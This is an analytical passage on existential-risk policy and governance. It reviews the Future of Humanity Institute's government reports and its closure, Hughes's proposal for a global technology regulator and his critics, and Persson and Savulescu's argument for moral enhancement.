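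There is weaker evidence that technology is more dangerous. Beckstead and Ord cite President Kennedy's later estimate that the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis was "somewhere between one out of three and even". They doubt that humanity could survive hundreds of centuries of such episodes. But Kennedy was guessing at the chance of a war, and most nuclear wars would leave survivors, so his estimate is a good reason to fear catastrophe but a much poorer guide to the chance of extinction.

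For engineered diseases, they relied on past experiments, including the mousepox work and the creation of H5N1 flu strains that spread through the air between ferrets. Supporters of the flu experiments said they helped with vaccines and disease surveillance. Opponents replied that the experiments did little for vaccines, and that laboratories sequenced natural flu samples too slowly for the results to help much with surveillance.

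Experts on AI disagreed more openly. Bostrom and Vincent Müller had asked the 100 most-cited AI researchers when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Only 29 replied. The median answer gave a 50 per cent chance by 2050, and the respondents put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome for humanity at 8 per cent. By contrast, about 20 leading researchers who met in 2009 under the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence were sceptical that people would lose control of intelligent machines on a large scale.

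Beckstead and Ord warned readers against taking the survey at face value, partly because people who build AI systems are not experts in forecasting their effects on society. They criticised the 2009 panel for inviting nobody with the opposing view and giving no reasons for its confidence. They concluded only that nobody could rule out a genuine risk. This conclusion follows from the evidence and is compatible with almost any probability above zero.

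Their recommendations were equally cautious. They wanted the government to include existential risks in its horizon scanning (the routine search for future problems), risk assessments and policy research. For engineered disease, they also recommended regulation that could adapt as biology advanced and an intelligence service able to detect misuse. They did not propose a new authority or a budget. They explained that even modest regulation might fail because its costs fall on regulators and a few industries, which notice them, while its benefits are spread thinly over everyone and are largely invisible.

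The authors essentially chose the dangers themselves, though they cited experts who took each one seriously. Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh supplied a case study for the chapter on geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the planet's climate or oceans. They noted that a single country or even a wealthy individual might be able to do it.

The government made no promise to act on any of this, and the volume carried a notice that its contents were not the policy of any government. Sandberg lists the chapter among the institute's policy reports but doesn't say that it led to any decision. He does show that British politicians later paid attention to the institute's work. In 2021 its staff helped to write *Future Proof*, a report on the UK's resilience to extreme risks, which the Paymaster General praised in a speech. The prime minister quoted Ord's book *The Precipice* at the United Nations. These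 mentions are evidence that ministers or their speechwriters were reading the institute's work, but they don't show that the government did anything differently, or that the 2014 chapter caused any change.

### From 107 ideas to three

Finland's foreign ministry funded the second attempt, the Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017), from the start. Six authors wrote it for diplomats and international officials. The Global Priorities Project was a collaboration between the Oxford institute and the Centre for Effective Altruism, which promotes using evidence to find the most effective ways of doing good.

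The team collected 107 proposals from its own brainstorming and from meetings with outside experts, including a joint session of the Oxford and Cambridge centres in June 2016. It removed duplicates and ideas that were too vague, too narrow or irrelevant to the international community. Each member then scored the rest independently, in random order, for difficulty, value and the resources already devoted to the problem. The top 15 went forward, along with two others chosen to represent neglected categories. The team cut these 17 to six after further study, then to three with help from specialists. More than 50 researchers and policymakers took part in the process.

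This was more open than the selection in 2014, because readers can see many of the rejected ideas and the reasons for rejecting them. For instance, the authors dropped a prize for disease surveillance because the field already had enough money. After feedback from a workshop, they also dropped one of the final six proposals, which called for a large increase in funding for research on existential risk. That proposal would have benefited the two centres directly, so outside consultation may have been a useful check on self-interest. The check was incomplete, however, because the authors still recommended more reports on existential risk and named both centres among the bodies that might write them.

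Their first recommendation was for governments to develop rules for research on solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, most likely with particles in the upper atmosphere. If a war or pandemic stopped anyone from renewing a thick layer of particles for more than a few months, temperatures would rise very quickly. The authors wanted rules for outdoor experiments before pressure to use the technology became strong, but they took no position on rules for using it, because experts disagreed. Rules written too early may not fit the eventual technology, but if governments wait, the technology may be ready first. The authors also admitted that discussing geoengineering at all might weaken efforts to cut emissions.

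The second recommendation was for international plans and exercises for severe engineered pandemics, with health agencies, police and the members of the Biological Weapons Convention rehearsing together. Existing plans mostly covered natural outbreaks within one country or region. There was some evidence that exercises change policy. The US government bought enough smallpox vaccine for every citizen in 2002, partly because of a smallpox exercise. But a country that takes part may have to reveal its defences, so the most thorough exercises might be possible only among close allies, who need practice in cooperating less than other countries do.

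Finally, the Global Priorities Project wanted to build international attention and support for reducing existential risk through UN statements, training courses, representatives for future generations or a dedicated UN office. It had little confidence in its ability to predict the effect. It conceded that all of these options might be carried out without any tangible result, and that too many reports "end up gathering dust in cabinets".

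The traceable consequences are mostly work on the same subjects. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, one of the six authors, represented the Oxford institute at the Biological Weapons Convention in December 2017. Ord, whom the authors had thanked for his comments, contributed to the UN's *Human Development Report* in 2020 and advised the Secretary-General's office. The third recommendation came closest to being fulfilled, partly through work by the group that had made it.

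Covid-19 better explains the wider interest that followed. The 2017 paper had observed that international action often depends on a traumatic shared event. Sandberg agrees that the pandemic made decision-makers think far more about global risks, though he thinks the institute's earlier work had shown them it could be useful. The institute's researchers set up a forecasting project that produced analysis for officials in several governments. Years of writing reports that went unread or half-read may have been valuable here, since officials in an emergency turn to people who already know the subject, but this is very difficult to test.

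### Why the Oxford institute closed

A short statement replaced the institute's website on 16 April 2024, according to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research Shuts Down* quotes the statement's main passage, which blames "increasing administrative headwinds" in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed the institute. In 2020 the Faculty stopped the institute from raising money or hiring, and in late 2023 it decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts.

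Sandberg gives the same dates and lists more grievances. The institute was used to moving quickly, while the Faculty had rigid rules and made decisions slowly. One administrator jokingly defined a unit of work, the "Oxford", as reading and writing 308 emails, which is what it had taken to get one small grant into the institute's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. The AI governance team, by then the largest in the institute, left the university in 2021 to escape the restrictions and became an independent organisation. Other researchers left during the freeze, and the institute could not replace them.

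These accounts, like Bostrom's phrase "death by bureaucracy", come from the people who lost the dispute. They show that the Faculty closed the institute in stages, but they are weak evidence of the Faculty's reasons. The scale of the institute's funding was probably part of the trouble. In 2018 the institute received what was then the largest donation in the Faculty's history, and Sandberg says much of it remained unspent because the Faculty had little administrative capacity to hire and later froze hiring.

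A philosophy faculty dissolved the institute by declining to renew some contracts, which is also relevant to the fear that nobody will dare to dissolve a body that claims to prevent extinction. However, no public authority took part in the decision, and the people whose survival the institute studied had no more say in closing it than in opening it.

### A vanguard with donors

Bell and Taillandier's charge of vanguardism concerns both who identifies humanity's priorities and who pursues them. They direct it at transhumanist thought in general rather than at the two centres, but they draw on work from the Oxford institute. In a 2020 paper, Bostrom and his colleagues Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn wanted institutions that would ensure "that the right experts are selected, listened to, and understood". Bell and Taillandier also find a conservative tendency in the paper, because it presents continuity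 in the distribution of wealth and power as desirable for anyone who dislikes seeing them concentrated or reshuffled.

The charge fits the way the centres set priorities quite well. Sandberg says the Oxford institute's job was to "find things deserving of being recognized, show that they matter" and eventually hand them to others. Its staff did not ask the public which things those were. The 2017 report likewise drew on consultations with scientists, diplomats and officials, not the public. Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp later criticised the field's values and methods more broadly. The charge fits the way the centres pursued their priorities less well, because they depended on elected governments to carry out their recommendations, and governments often didn't.

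Funding raises a separate problem. Bell and Taillandier note the Oxford institute's extensive funding from the technology world, and they want political scientists to study the philanthropic and corporate networks that spread transhumanist ideas. The worry is that a few rich donors can decide which dangers experts study, and so which ones ministers eventually hear about. Donors can do this without dictating conclusions, by funding researchers who already share their concerns.

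The institute's accounts give this worry some support. According to Sandberg, about 60 per cent of its funding between 2005 and 2016 came from the Martin School, with the rest split evenly between the insurer Amlin and private donors. The sums he lists total roughly £4.2 million. Open Philanthropy, a single foundation, granted £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, in all more than three times as much. Elon Musk had also given £1 million in 2015 through a sister organisation, according to *Oxford shuts down institute run by Elon Musk-backed philosopher* (2024). Tallinn, a founder of the Cambridge centre, which studies the dangers of AI, was also an early investor in the AI company Anthropic.

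Bostrom's book turned towards AI in 2009, and the institute hired its first technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012, several years before the grants from Musk and Open Philanthropy. These donors therefore expanded an existing programme, which counts against the simplest version of the complaint. Public money had also constrained the researchers, because its conditions pushed them towards work they thought less important. Sandberg says unrestricted money from a foundation "aligned with FHI's mission" let them pursue what mattered most. This gave them more academic freedom, but it also meant that the main funder was unlikely to question the mission.

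The centres' best defence is that they had no power to compel anyone, published their work and could be ignored. They easily pass the liberal test because they could not compel anyone. It is also largely true that they published their work. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Archived Papers* remain online and include proposals to the British government for a national institute for biological security and a new system of risk management, so critics can check the reasoning. Outsiders have much less opportunity to check what a seconded researcher tells a minister in private.

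The fate of the 2014 and 2017 recommendations suggests that governments could ignore the centres. But doing so is safe only when officials can hear from other experts, and on a new subject there may be very few. In the 2014 chapter, for example, Beckstead and Ord quoted the sceptical AI panel fairly and at length but thought it had dismissed the danger too easily, and no panel member wrote an accompanying reply.

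## James Hughes's global technology regulator

The Oxford and Cambridge centres could only advise governments. James Hughes, a sociologist at Trinity College in Connecticut, wanted international agencies that could inspect laboratories and trigger sanctions or military action against countries that refused inspection. *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* (Hughes, 2007) presented these agencies as an alternative to giving up dangerous technologies altogether. Hughes was also executive director of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank for technoprogressives, the transhumanists who want democratic governments to regulate new technologies and share them widely.

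### Joy's call for relinquishment

In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published an essay on the dangers of genetic engineering, nanotechnology and intelligent robots in Wired, a magazine usually enthusiastic about technology. He thought these differed from older weapons because they could copy themselves. An engineered virus, for example, could spread around the world from a single release. His remedy, which he called relinquishment, was to stop developing the technologies that were too dangerous by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

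Hughes agreed with Joy about the danger and thought that even a small chance of such a catastrophe justified dramatic action. But he didn't believe governments would ever accept a ban. After the Second World War, many scientists and peace activists had wanted every country to renounce nuclear weapons. The nuclear-armed states refused because they thought their security depended on the weapons, and the growth of nuclear energy meant that a useful industry was producing material for bombs. Hughes saw the same difficulty with Joy's three technologies because they were dual-use, meaning that the knowledge needed to do harm with them was also needed to cure diseases or produce clean energy.

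A ban would also weaken the defences of the countries that obeyed it. After the United States signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, the Soviet Union and several other signatories secretly expanded their weapons programmes. Developing a vaccine against smallpox or Ebola requires research on the virus itself, so a country that gave up such research would have to trust that every other country and every terrorist group had given it up too.

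Hughes's last reason was that nature is also dangerous. New technology might protect people from flu pandemics, asteroids and rapid climate change, and research on ageing might save billions of lives. He thought that, over several decades, renouncing technology could be riskier than developing it. This argument is good for pandemics and ageing but weaker for extinction, since Beckstead and Ord later gave reasons to think the natural risk of extinction is very low.

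The argument from defence is the strongest of these, although it makes a regulator's job harder. A laboratory that wants to test a vaccine against an engineered virus may first have to make the virus. An inspector who finds the virus can't tell from that alone whether the laboratory is developing a defence or planning an attack.

The political argument is a bigger problem for Hughes because it also applies to his own plan. If governments won't give up a technology for safety, they may not open their military laboratories to foreign inspectors either. Hughes admitted that his agencies might sound "as quixotic" as abolition. His best defence is that a government gives up less under inspection than under a ban, because it loses some secrecy but keeps the medicines, energy and profits.

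Joy's and Hughes's views were also closer than Hughes suggested. Joy wanted to give up only some technologies, and Hughes wanted officials to keep some research out of print. In 2005 Joy and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and fervent defender of new technology, condemned the publication of the 1918 flu virus's genome. They called for international agreements to limit such publications, and Hughes quoted their article alongside his own proposal for controls.

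### What the agencies would do

Hughes found the existing international rules weak. The Codex Alimentarius, a joint venture of two UN agencies, sets safety guidelines for food, including genetically modified crops, but countries may ignore them. The UN Security Council requires every state to keep weapons technology away from terrorists, but most states had not brought their own laws into line with such agreements. Hughes wanted treaties that would set up agencies to check what happened inside each country.

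The agencies would send inspectors to public and private laboratories, set common safety standards, track dangerous materials and make sure laboratories trained and vetted their staff. Hughes adopted a scheme from the Harvard biologist George Church for controlling DNA synthesisers, the machines that assemble genetic material to order. Manufacturers would fit each machine with an electronic locator, program it to refuse the sequences of dangerous pathogens, sell it only to approved laboratories and register it with an international authority.

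Monitoring would extend well beyond laboratories. Satellites would look for the heat given off by runaway replicators, and the World Health Organization's outbreak network would look for new diseases. Intelligence analysts would read scientific journals to identify worrying research and the people pursuing it. National and international authorities would review some papers by university, company and government researchers before publication and remove dangerous details.

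Hughes thought inspecting a "facility" made no sense for AI, because dangerous software might appear anywhere on the internet. He thought a mind might even emerge spontaneously from the network's complexity. He therefore wanted the groups that fight computer viruses to work with police and cyberwarfare agencies to watch for "self-willed" programs. This part of the plan has dated badly, because companies now train the most capable AI systems in enormous data centres full of specialised chips, and these centres are much easier to find than a small biology laboratory. But control remains difficult after training, because people can copy a finished model and run it on far less hardware.

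Hughes also wanted governments to pay for safer designs and for defences such as vaccines, because the market wouldn't supply them. The US government had found this with Bioshield, a multibillion-dollar programme to buy treatments against biological weapons, which failed to interest the big drug companies. He proposed taxing the firms that profited from risky technologies to help pay for making those technologies safe.

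In a hypothetical case, the locator on a registered DNA synthesiser stops transmitting. The agency asks the national government to find the machine, but the government replies that it belongs to a secret defence laboratory and turns the inspectors away. The locator may have broken, or someone may be making a weapon. Hughes wanted "triggers" for enforcement, from economic sanctions to military force, but he didn't say how much evidence would justify enforcement or who would judge it.

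He was similarly vague about how much danger the agencies should tolerate. He told the story of the physicist Arthur Compton, who was asked before the first atomic test what to do about a calculation that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Compton reportedly thought that losing the war would be better than running a risk of three in a million or more. Hughes asked whether that was the right limit but didn't propose one of his own.

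In the essay, Hughes explains very clearly what the agencies could compel, but he says almost nothing about who would choose their members, who could overrule them or what they would have to publish. He expected popular pressure to keep them honest, but he mainly feared that companies and governments would weaken or capture them. He didn't provide for the possibility that a powerful agency would make bad decisions.

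No government has adopted the whole plan. The closest thing to Church's scheme is a voluntary consortium that several gene-synthesis companies formed in 2009. Its members screen orders and customers, but a buyer can still look for a company outside it.

### The arms-control precedents

Hughes took his model from the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957. The agency promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and checks that countries aren't diverting material to weapons, a task that grew after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. Governments could accept its inspectors because they could keep their nuclear power stations. Hughes thought an agency of this kind was the only approach that had made any progress, though he considered the progress slight.

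Hughes blamed the agency's failures on its lack of enforcement power. The United Nations could not make Iraq, Iran or North Korea cooperate, and he thought this weakness had contributed to the US government's case for invading Iraq in 2003. But in March 2003 the agency's director told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. The invasion began about two weeks later, and the occupying forces found no such programme. Hughes himself noted that the mobile germ laboratories cited by the Bush administration had turned out not to exist. More enforcement power would not have solved the problem of a powerful state going to war despite the inspectors' correct findings. If the agency had been able to trigger a war, the quality of its evidence and its independence from powerful members would have mattered even more.

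Nuclear inspection is also unusually easy because enriching uranium takes rare materials and large plants. Hughes conceded that researchers could do dangerous biology in very small facilities, and he concluded that monitoring would have to be more invasive than anything attempted for nuclear power. Yet even the United States and Russia refused "anytime, anywhere" inspections of their nuclear sites when they negotiated arms reductions in the early 1990s.

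The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectorate. During the 1990s its members negotiated over a protocol that would have added visits to laboratories. In July 2001 the Bush administration rejected the draft protocol, and the negotiations collapsed. The United States remained a member of the treaty, although Hughes wrote that it "withdrew" in 2001. He correctly identified some of the reasons for the rejection, which included protecting companies' trade secrets and the secrecy of American biodefence research. American officials also argued that the proposed inspections would not catch cheats.

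The mistake hides a problem with Hughes's argument. The United States accepted the ban on biological weapons but refused the inspections. If it had left the treaty, that would have been evidence that powerful countries won't accept such a ban. Hughes thought that regulation was politically feasible and prohibition was not, but governments found it easier to agree to prohibit biological weapons than to let anyone verify the prohibition. In his favour, the prohibition covered weapons rather than all of biology, so it was much narrower than a ban on genetic engineering would have been.

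The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Hughes didn't discuss, would have been a better precedent for his regulator. Since 1997 it has combined a ban on chemical weapons with routine inspections of commercial chemical plants, and by 2023 its members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. Companies with trade secrets have evidently come to accept inspections. But no member has used its right to demand a surprise inspection of another, and Syria used chemical weapons after joining. The treaty is good evidence that international inspectors can oversee a private industry when governments want them to, but much weaker evidence that they can catch a government determined to cheat.

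### Open societies and secret research

Hughes knew that so much monitoring would raise "grave questions" about freedom, but he argued that freedom helps regulators find dangers. In his view, the main threats come from secret military programmes and from groups hiding in closed countries. In an open society, trade unions and campaign groups can investigate a laboratory, and doctors can report a strange pattern of disease without fear of arrest. Democracies can also support independent advisers, such as the Office of Technology Assessment, which served the US Congress until 1995.

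The 1979 anthrax leak from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk is good evidence for this. It killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed. It is hard to imagine an American or British government keeping a similar secret for 13 years with journalists, lawyers and bereaved families asking questions.

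Open societies also miss some threats, though. Aum Shinrikyo, a religious sect with many well-educated members, made nerve gas in democratic Japan and released it on the Tokyo subway in 1995. After letters containing anthrax killed five Americans in 2001, the FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory had sent them. Democracies also have secret laboratories, and the United States rejected the protocol partly to protect some of its own. Openness varies between institutions as well as between countries, so Hughes's argument supports opening military laboratories everywhere more clearly than it supports trusting democracies.

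It also conflicts with parts of his own plan. Outsiders can spot a danger only if they know about the research, but Hughes wanted authorities to censor some papers. He also favoured nanotechnology factories with encrypted software that only vetted engineers could read, which would leave fewer people able to notice a safeguard that didn't work.

The United States has since tried a limited version of his publication review. Hughes mentioned the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which the Bush administration had created to advise on research that terrorists could misuse. In December 2011 the board recommended that two journals withhold the methods used to make H5N1 flu spread between ferrets. It reversed this recommendation in March 2012 after the scientists revised their papers, voting 12 to 6 on the more disputed one, and the journals published both. Withholding the details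 was difficult partly because nobody had a workable way to share them with the health researchers who needed them while keeping them from everyone else.

Hughes could reduce the conflict by making the agencies publish everything except the dangerous details. They could announce which laboratories they had inspected, how many papers they had cut and why, and let researchers appeal to an independent court. Such rules, none of which Hughes proposed, would help his regime pass the liberal test. It fails without them because inspectors could enter private laboratories and analysts could watch scientists whom nobody suspected of anything.

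### Transhumanists who disagreed

Some of the strongest opposition came from other transhumanists, including the extropian Max More, who preferred markets and voluntary cooperation to central direction. In 2004 he proposed the proactionary principle in reply to the precautionary principle, under which regulators restrict a technology until its developers show that it is safe. Because More valued people's freedom to innovate, he put the burden of proof on those who wanted to restrict a technology. He also wanted officials to consider the benefits a restriction would prevent as well as the harm.

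Hughes counted lost benefits, as More recommended, when he argued that renouncing technology could be riskier than developing it. But they disagreed about the burden of proof. Under More's principle, officials would need good evidence of danger before interfering with a laboratory, while Hughes's inspectors would visit to look for that evidence. More's rule suits dangers that people can learn about from small accidents, but not dangers such as a replicator or an engineered plague.

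Hughes also answered the complaint that regulators stifle invention. He pointed out that most innovation in the twentieth century came from large universities, companies and military laboratories that worked under regulation, and he thought public money for safer technology would stimulate more research than the rules prevented. The history shows that regulation and innovation can coexist, but not how much else people might have invented with fewer rules, a loss More wanted officials to count.

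Steve Fuller, a sociologist at the University of Warwick, made a more unusual objection in an essay for the IEET. He called Bostrom's fear of superintelligence "rather un-transhumanist in spirit" because Bostrom treated risk only as a threat and never as an opportunity. The criticism also bears on any body meant to prevent disasters. Fuller thought a catastrophe that killed many people was much more likely than one that killed everybody, and that large disruptions allow reforms that ordinary politics would block. His model was Herman Kahn, the American Cold War nuclear strategist who planned in detail for life after a nuclear war. Fuller advised imagining that some disasters had already happened and redesigning society so that it could carry on.

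This is sensible advice about resilience, and Hughes could accept it, since he wanted vaccines and rapid countermeasures as well as inspections. But it fails as an objection to preventing existential risks, because people can profit from a disaster only if they survive it with their prospects intact, and an existential catastrophe by definition leaves nobody in that position. Fuller's remark that the Cold War "succeeded on its own terms" has the weakness that Bostrom and his colleagues identified in survival records, since only survivors could make it. Fuller conceded that those who didn't survive a radical change might not share the survivors' good opinion of it.

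### Objections to a global regulator

Critics outside transhumanism have doubted that any global regulator could work. Lerner (2018), a law professor at George Mason University, argued in *The Tower of Babel Revisited* that countries would see the drawbacks and benefits too differently to agree. Those with a great deal to gain from AI or nanotechnology would refuse to surrender control. Lerner also thought that small groups could experiment cheaply and in secret, so only very intrusive monitoring would catch them.

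Lerner fairly states the problem of the single hold-out. The best reply is that such a country's agreement is necessary even if it is hard to get, and that an imperfect regulator could still help by making dangerous work slower, more expensive and easier to detect. These replies don't make an agreement likely, however, and Hughes could only hope for a worldwide movement strong enough to force governments into one.

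Lerner's more original argument is that many independent efforts are better than one. He says large organisations tend towards groupthink, in which people adopt the opinions of their colleagues and superiors, as did the analysts who failed to foresee the collapse of the Soviet Union. He imagines ten teams working separately on a problem, each with a 10 per cent chance of solving it. The chance that all ten fail is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65 per cent. He thinks this is considerably better than the chance of success if all the researchers worked together.

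The calculation is correct if the teams are independent, but it also supports Hughes when the danger comes from the research itself. Suppose ten countries each permit an experiment that has a 10 per cent chance of causing a global catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is also about 65 per cent. Independent efforts are valuable in the search for a vaccine, where one success is enough, but dangerous where one failure could cause a catastrophe. Countries could therefore adopt common limits on the most dangerous experiments and still have many separate laboratories looking for cures. An agency could also guard against groupthink by putting a disputed danger before a fact forum.

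Lerner further argues that voters can hold a national government to account much more easily than a vague network of international bodies. He criticises Joy and Kurzweil for wanting scientific organisations to agree on limits to publication, a decision he thinks politicians should make. He also finds it odd that they called for a new Manhattan Project in the same article, since the original was an American programme that accepted little help even from Britain. The two proposals are compatible, because a country can develop its own vaccines while agreeing with others on what to publish. The Manhattan Project is a poor example of national accountability, since voters and most members of Congress knew nothing about it.

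The lack of accountability is still a serious objection to Hughes's agencies, which would have no voters. But national elections don't solve the problem either. If a government licenses an experiment that could kill everyone, only its own citizens can vote it out beforehand. So neither Lerner's national governments nor Hughes's agencies would be democratically accountable to everyone at risk.

In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, Thierer (2023) called a global regulatory authority for AI unwise and unlikely to work. Writing for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, he pointed to a long record of countries breaking arms treaties or refusing to join them. The Soviet Union, South Africa and Iraq broke the Biological Weapons Convention, and more than 30 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, refused to join the 1997 treaty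 against landmines. He thought that innovators would move to countries with looser rules, and that monitoring would discourage useful as well as dangerous research because both rely on the same basic science. He was criticizing Bostrom, but most of his objections also apply to Hughes's proposal.

The record is weaker evidence against a global regulator than it first appears. The Soviet Union cheated on a treaty that had no inspectors, which is a reason to include inspectors in future treaties. Thierer also mentions that the nuclear agency found ten drums of uranium missing in Libya in 2023, but the agency discovered the loss because it was tracking the drums. The possibility that innovators will move abroad is an argument for common international rules instead of national ones. Thierer accepts that the number of nuclear weapons fell from more than 63,000 in the 1980s to fewer than 14,000,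 though he doubts that anyone can separate the effect of treaties from that of the weapons' high cost.

Thierer's warning about useful research is harder to answer, since a scientist who must show unfinished work to foreign officials may reasonably fear that it will leak. The chemical industry's experience suggests that inspectors can keep this risk tolerable, but they mostly check known substances in large plants. A biology laboratory or an AI company has more secrets and would lose more if they leaked. Thierer would rely on constant communication between governments, together with professional codes and other informal rules. These cost much less than an inspectorate and can start sooner, but a company or government can break an informal rule when it expects to gain from doing so. In 2023 more than 60 countries endorsed principles for the military use of AI, and Thierer himself observes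 that each was free to interpret the text as it liked.

### From agencies to commitments

Hughes had said his agencies would need the support of a political movement, and in November 2014 he helped write a manifesto for one. He met two British activists, David Wood of the London Futurists and Amon Twyman, and members of the French transhumanist association at a conference in Paris. Their Technoprogressive Declaration, reprinted in IEET's *What is Technoprogressivism?* (2015), calls the world "unacceptably unequal and dangerous" and commits its signatories to technological progress and democracy. They wanted strong societies to regulate new technologies and make them available to everyone, and they sought allies among trade unionists, disability activists and campaigners for reproductive and digital rights.

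Existential risk takes up only a small part of the declaration. The signatories promised to work with movements trying to reduce such risks, and said that "transnational cooperation" could meet the threats. They didn't mention inspectors, sanctions or force. The declaration's broader programme probably attracted people who would have rejected Hughes's regulator, and Fuller was among the signatories. It also let the technoprogressives offer ordinary voters more than the prevention of a disaster that might never happen, such as a guaranteed income and wider access to healthcare. But a person could agree with all of it without supporting any particular institution.

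Wood's *Design commitments for trustworthy technoprogressive governance*, published later on his blog dw2 (2026), lists 28 commitments that people could use as a checklist for judging institutions and policies. Several address matters that Hughes left out. People affected by a decision should be able to appeal, officials should give reasons, and societies should keep several centres of expertise so that one mistake doesn't spread everywhere. This last commitment would meet much of Lerner's concern about groupthink. Wood also wants decisions made locally unless their consequences require wider coordination.

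Wood sides with Hughes against More on the burden of proof, at least for the worst dangers. The greater the possible catastrophe, the stronger the evidence of safety he wants from developers. They would have to provide it at the design stage for technologies that could escape during a test, such as engineered pathogens and misaligned AI (systems whose goals conflict with their makers' intentions). But he also places an "exceptionally high burden of proof" on any concentration of power that would be extremely difficult to reverse, and a world regulator with military force could easily fit that description. If such a regulator were the only way to control a dangerous technology, its supporters and the technology's developers would both have to prove their case, and Wood has no rule for what should happen if neither could. He acknowledges that some of his commitments conflict and recommends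 examining each conflict with an open mind.

Wood also leaves enforcement open. On dw2, he separates designing institutions that deserve trust from giving them enough power that governments and companies can't ignore them. Hughes's answer to the problem of power was sanctions and force, but he said little about how to make institutions trustworthy. Wood has thought much more carefully about trust, but for power he offers only possibilities to explore, including democratic control of essential infrastructure and coalitions of countries that still have enough economic influence to make others follow their rules.

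## Persson and Savulescu's case that liberal democracy cannot cope

Hughes hoped that ordinary people would push their governments into regulating dangerous technology, but the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu thought ordinary people were a large part of the problem. In *Unfit for the Future* (2012) and the articles before it, they argued that humans evolved to care about too few people over too short a time to handle modern technology safely, and that governments answerable to such voters would fail too. Francis Fukuyama had called liberal democracy the end of history. Persson and Savulescu replied that it would more likely "bring history to an end in a different sense", a line quoted in *Are drugs or democracy our bulwark against the apocalypse?*, BioEdge's notice of the book.

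Persson and Savulescu wanted to change the people who choose and run institutions rather than design a new institution. Haldane had similarly imagined biologists removing the emotions behind nationalism.

### The argument

Their case has four premises and two conclusions:

1. Harming people is easier than helping them to the same extent.
2. Technology lets ever smaller groups do ever greater harm.
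3. Human moral psychology favours the near future and the people closest to us.
4. Voters with this psychology won't choose the sacrifices that safety needs.
5. Liberal states may therefore have to accept more surveillance.
6. Scientists should therefore look for biomedical ways to make people more moral.

In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, Persson and Savulescu (2011) defended the first premise with an everyday example. Anyone with a car could kill several pedestrians on any day, but very few drivers ever get the chance to save as many lives. A human life depends on countless conditions, and a killer has to remove only one. The British bioethicist John Harris had called the premise absurd. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), he pointed to Jasper Schuringa, who helped stop a bomber on a flight carrying 290 people in 2009, and to the vaccine that eradicated smallpox. Persson and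 Savulescu replied that Schuringa's opportunity was extremely rare, and that eradication took a decade of work in every country, while terrorists releasing a modified virus at major airports could kill as many people much faster.

An attacker chooses the disease and the date, so defenders have to be ready for many attacks that never come, although Harris is right that a defence can work quickly once somebody has built it. One person might also end all worthwhile life on Earth, which Persson and Savulescu call Ultimate Harm, and nobody has an equal power to guarantee that such life will continue.

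An example with invented numbers shows how the second premise adds to the danger. Suppose ten million people could obtain a weapon capable of ending civilisation, and one in a million of them wants to use it. If each of these ten has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding in any year, the annual chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^10, or nearly 10 per cent. Curing nine of the ten would reduce this to 1 per cent, but civilisation would still have only about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century. A treatment would therefore have to reach almost everyone, and people who want to end civilisation are unlikely to volunteer for it. Harris quotes Persson and Savulescu's 2008 conclusion that safe and effective moral enhancement should be compulsory.

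The third and fourth premises are about ordinary people rather than murderers. For most of human history, people lived in small groups and could affect only their immediate surroundings. Persson and Savulescu think this left them with little feeling for distant strangers, numb to large numbers of victims and slow to feel responsible for harm they cause jointly with millions of others. Their main example is climate change. In *Moral Enhancement as a Possible Way Out*, a central chapter of the book, Persson and Savulescu (2012) cite Jared Diamond's finding that societies lived within their means when they were tiny or had a wise dictator. The world as a whole is not tiny and has no such ruler. They wrote that a government of scientifically trained people might act on its understanding of the danger, but a democracy has to persuade a majority first.

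Climate change is unlikely to kill everyone by itself. Persson and Savulescu connect it to greater dangers because they fear that countries short of water, land or oil will fight wars with weapons of mass destruction.

Persson and Savulescu's two conclusions address different parts of this problem. Surveillance might catch a terrorist, but it won't make voters care about the next century. A drug that made most voters more generous might get a carbon tax passed without having any effect on the terrorist.

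Surveillance threatens privacy, but in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, Persson and Savulescu (2016) doubt that people have a right to privacy. They argue that if people had such a right, an all-knowing God would violate it and so couldn't be perfectly good, yet nobody accuses God of violating privacy. The comparison leaves out the usual reason for the right, which is that officials may be spiteful, corrupt or mistaken. Believers think God is none of these. Bostrom's later and far more detailed proposal for surveillance faces the same difficulty.

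### Can drugs change moral behaviour?

Persson and Savulescu regard altruism and a sense of justice as the core of morality, and argue that both have a biological basis. They cite a study in which identical twins behaved much more alike than fraternal twins in a game about dividing money. If genes affect these dispositions, drugs might affect them too.

Their most promising candidate was oxytocin, a hormone involved in childbirth, breastfeeding and bonding between couples. In 2005 Michael Kosfeld and colleagues gave volunteers a nasal spray containing either oxytocin or a placebo before a game of trust. In the game, one player, the investor, hands money to another, and the experimenters triple it. If the investor hands over £10, the other player receives £30, and the investor makes a profit only if the other player returns more than £10. Investors who had taken oxytocin handed over significantly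 more than those who had taken the placebo.

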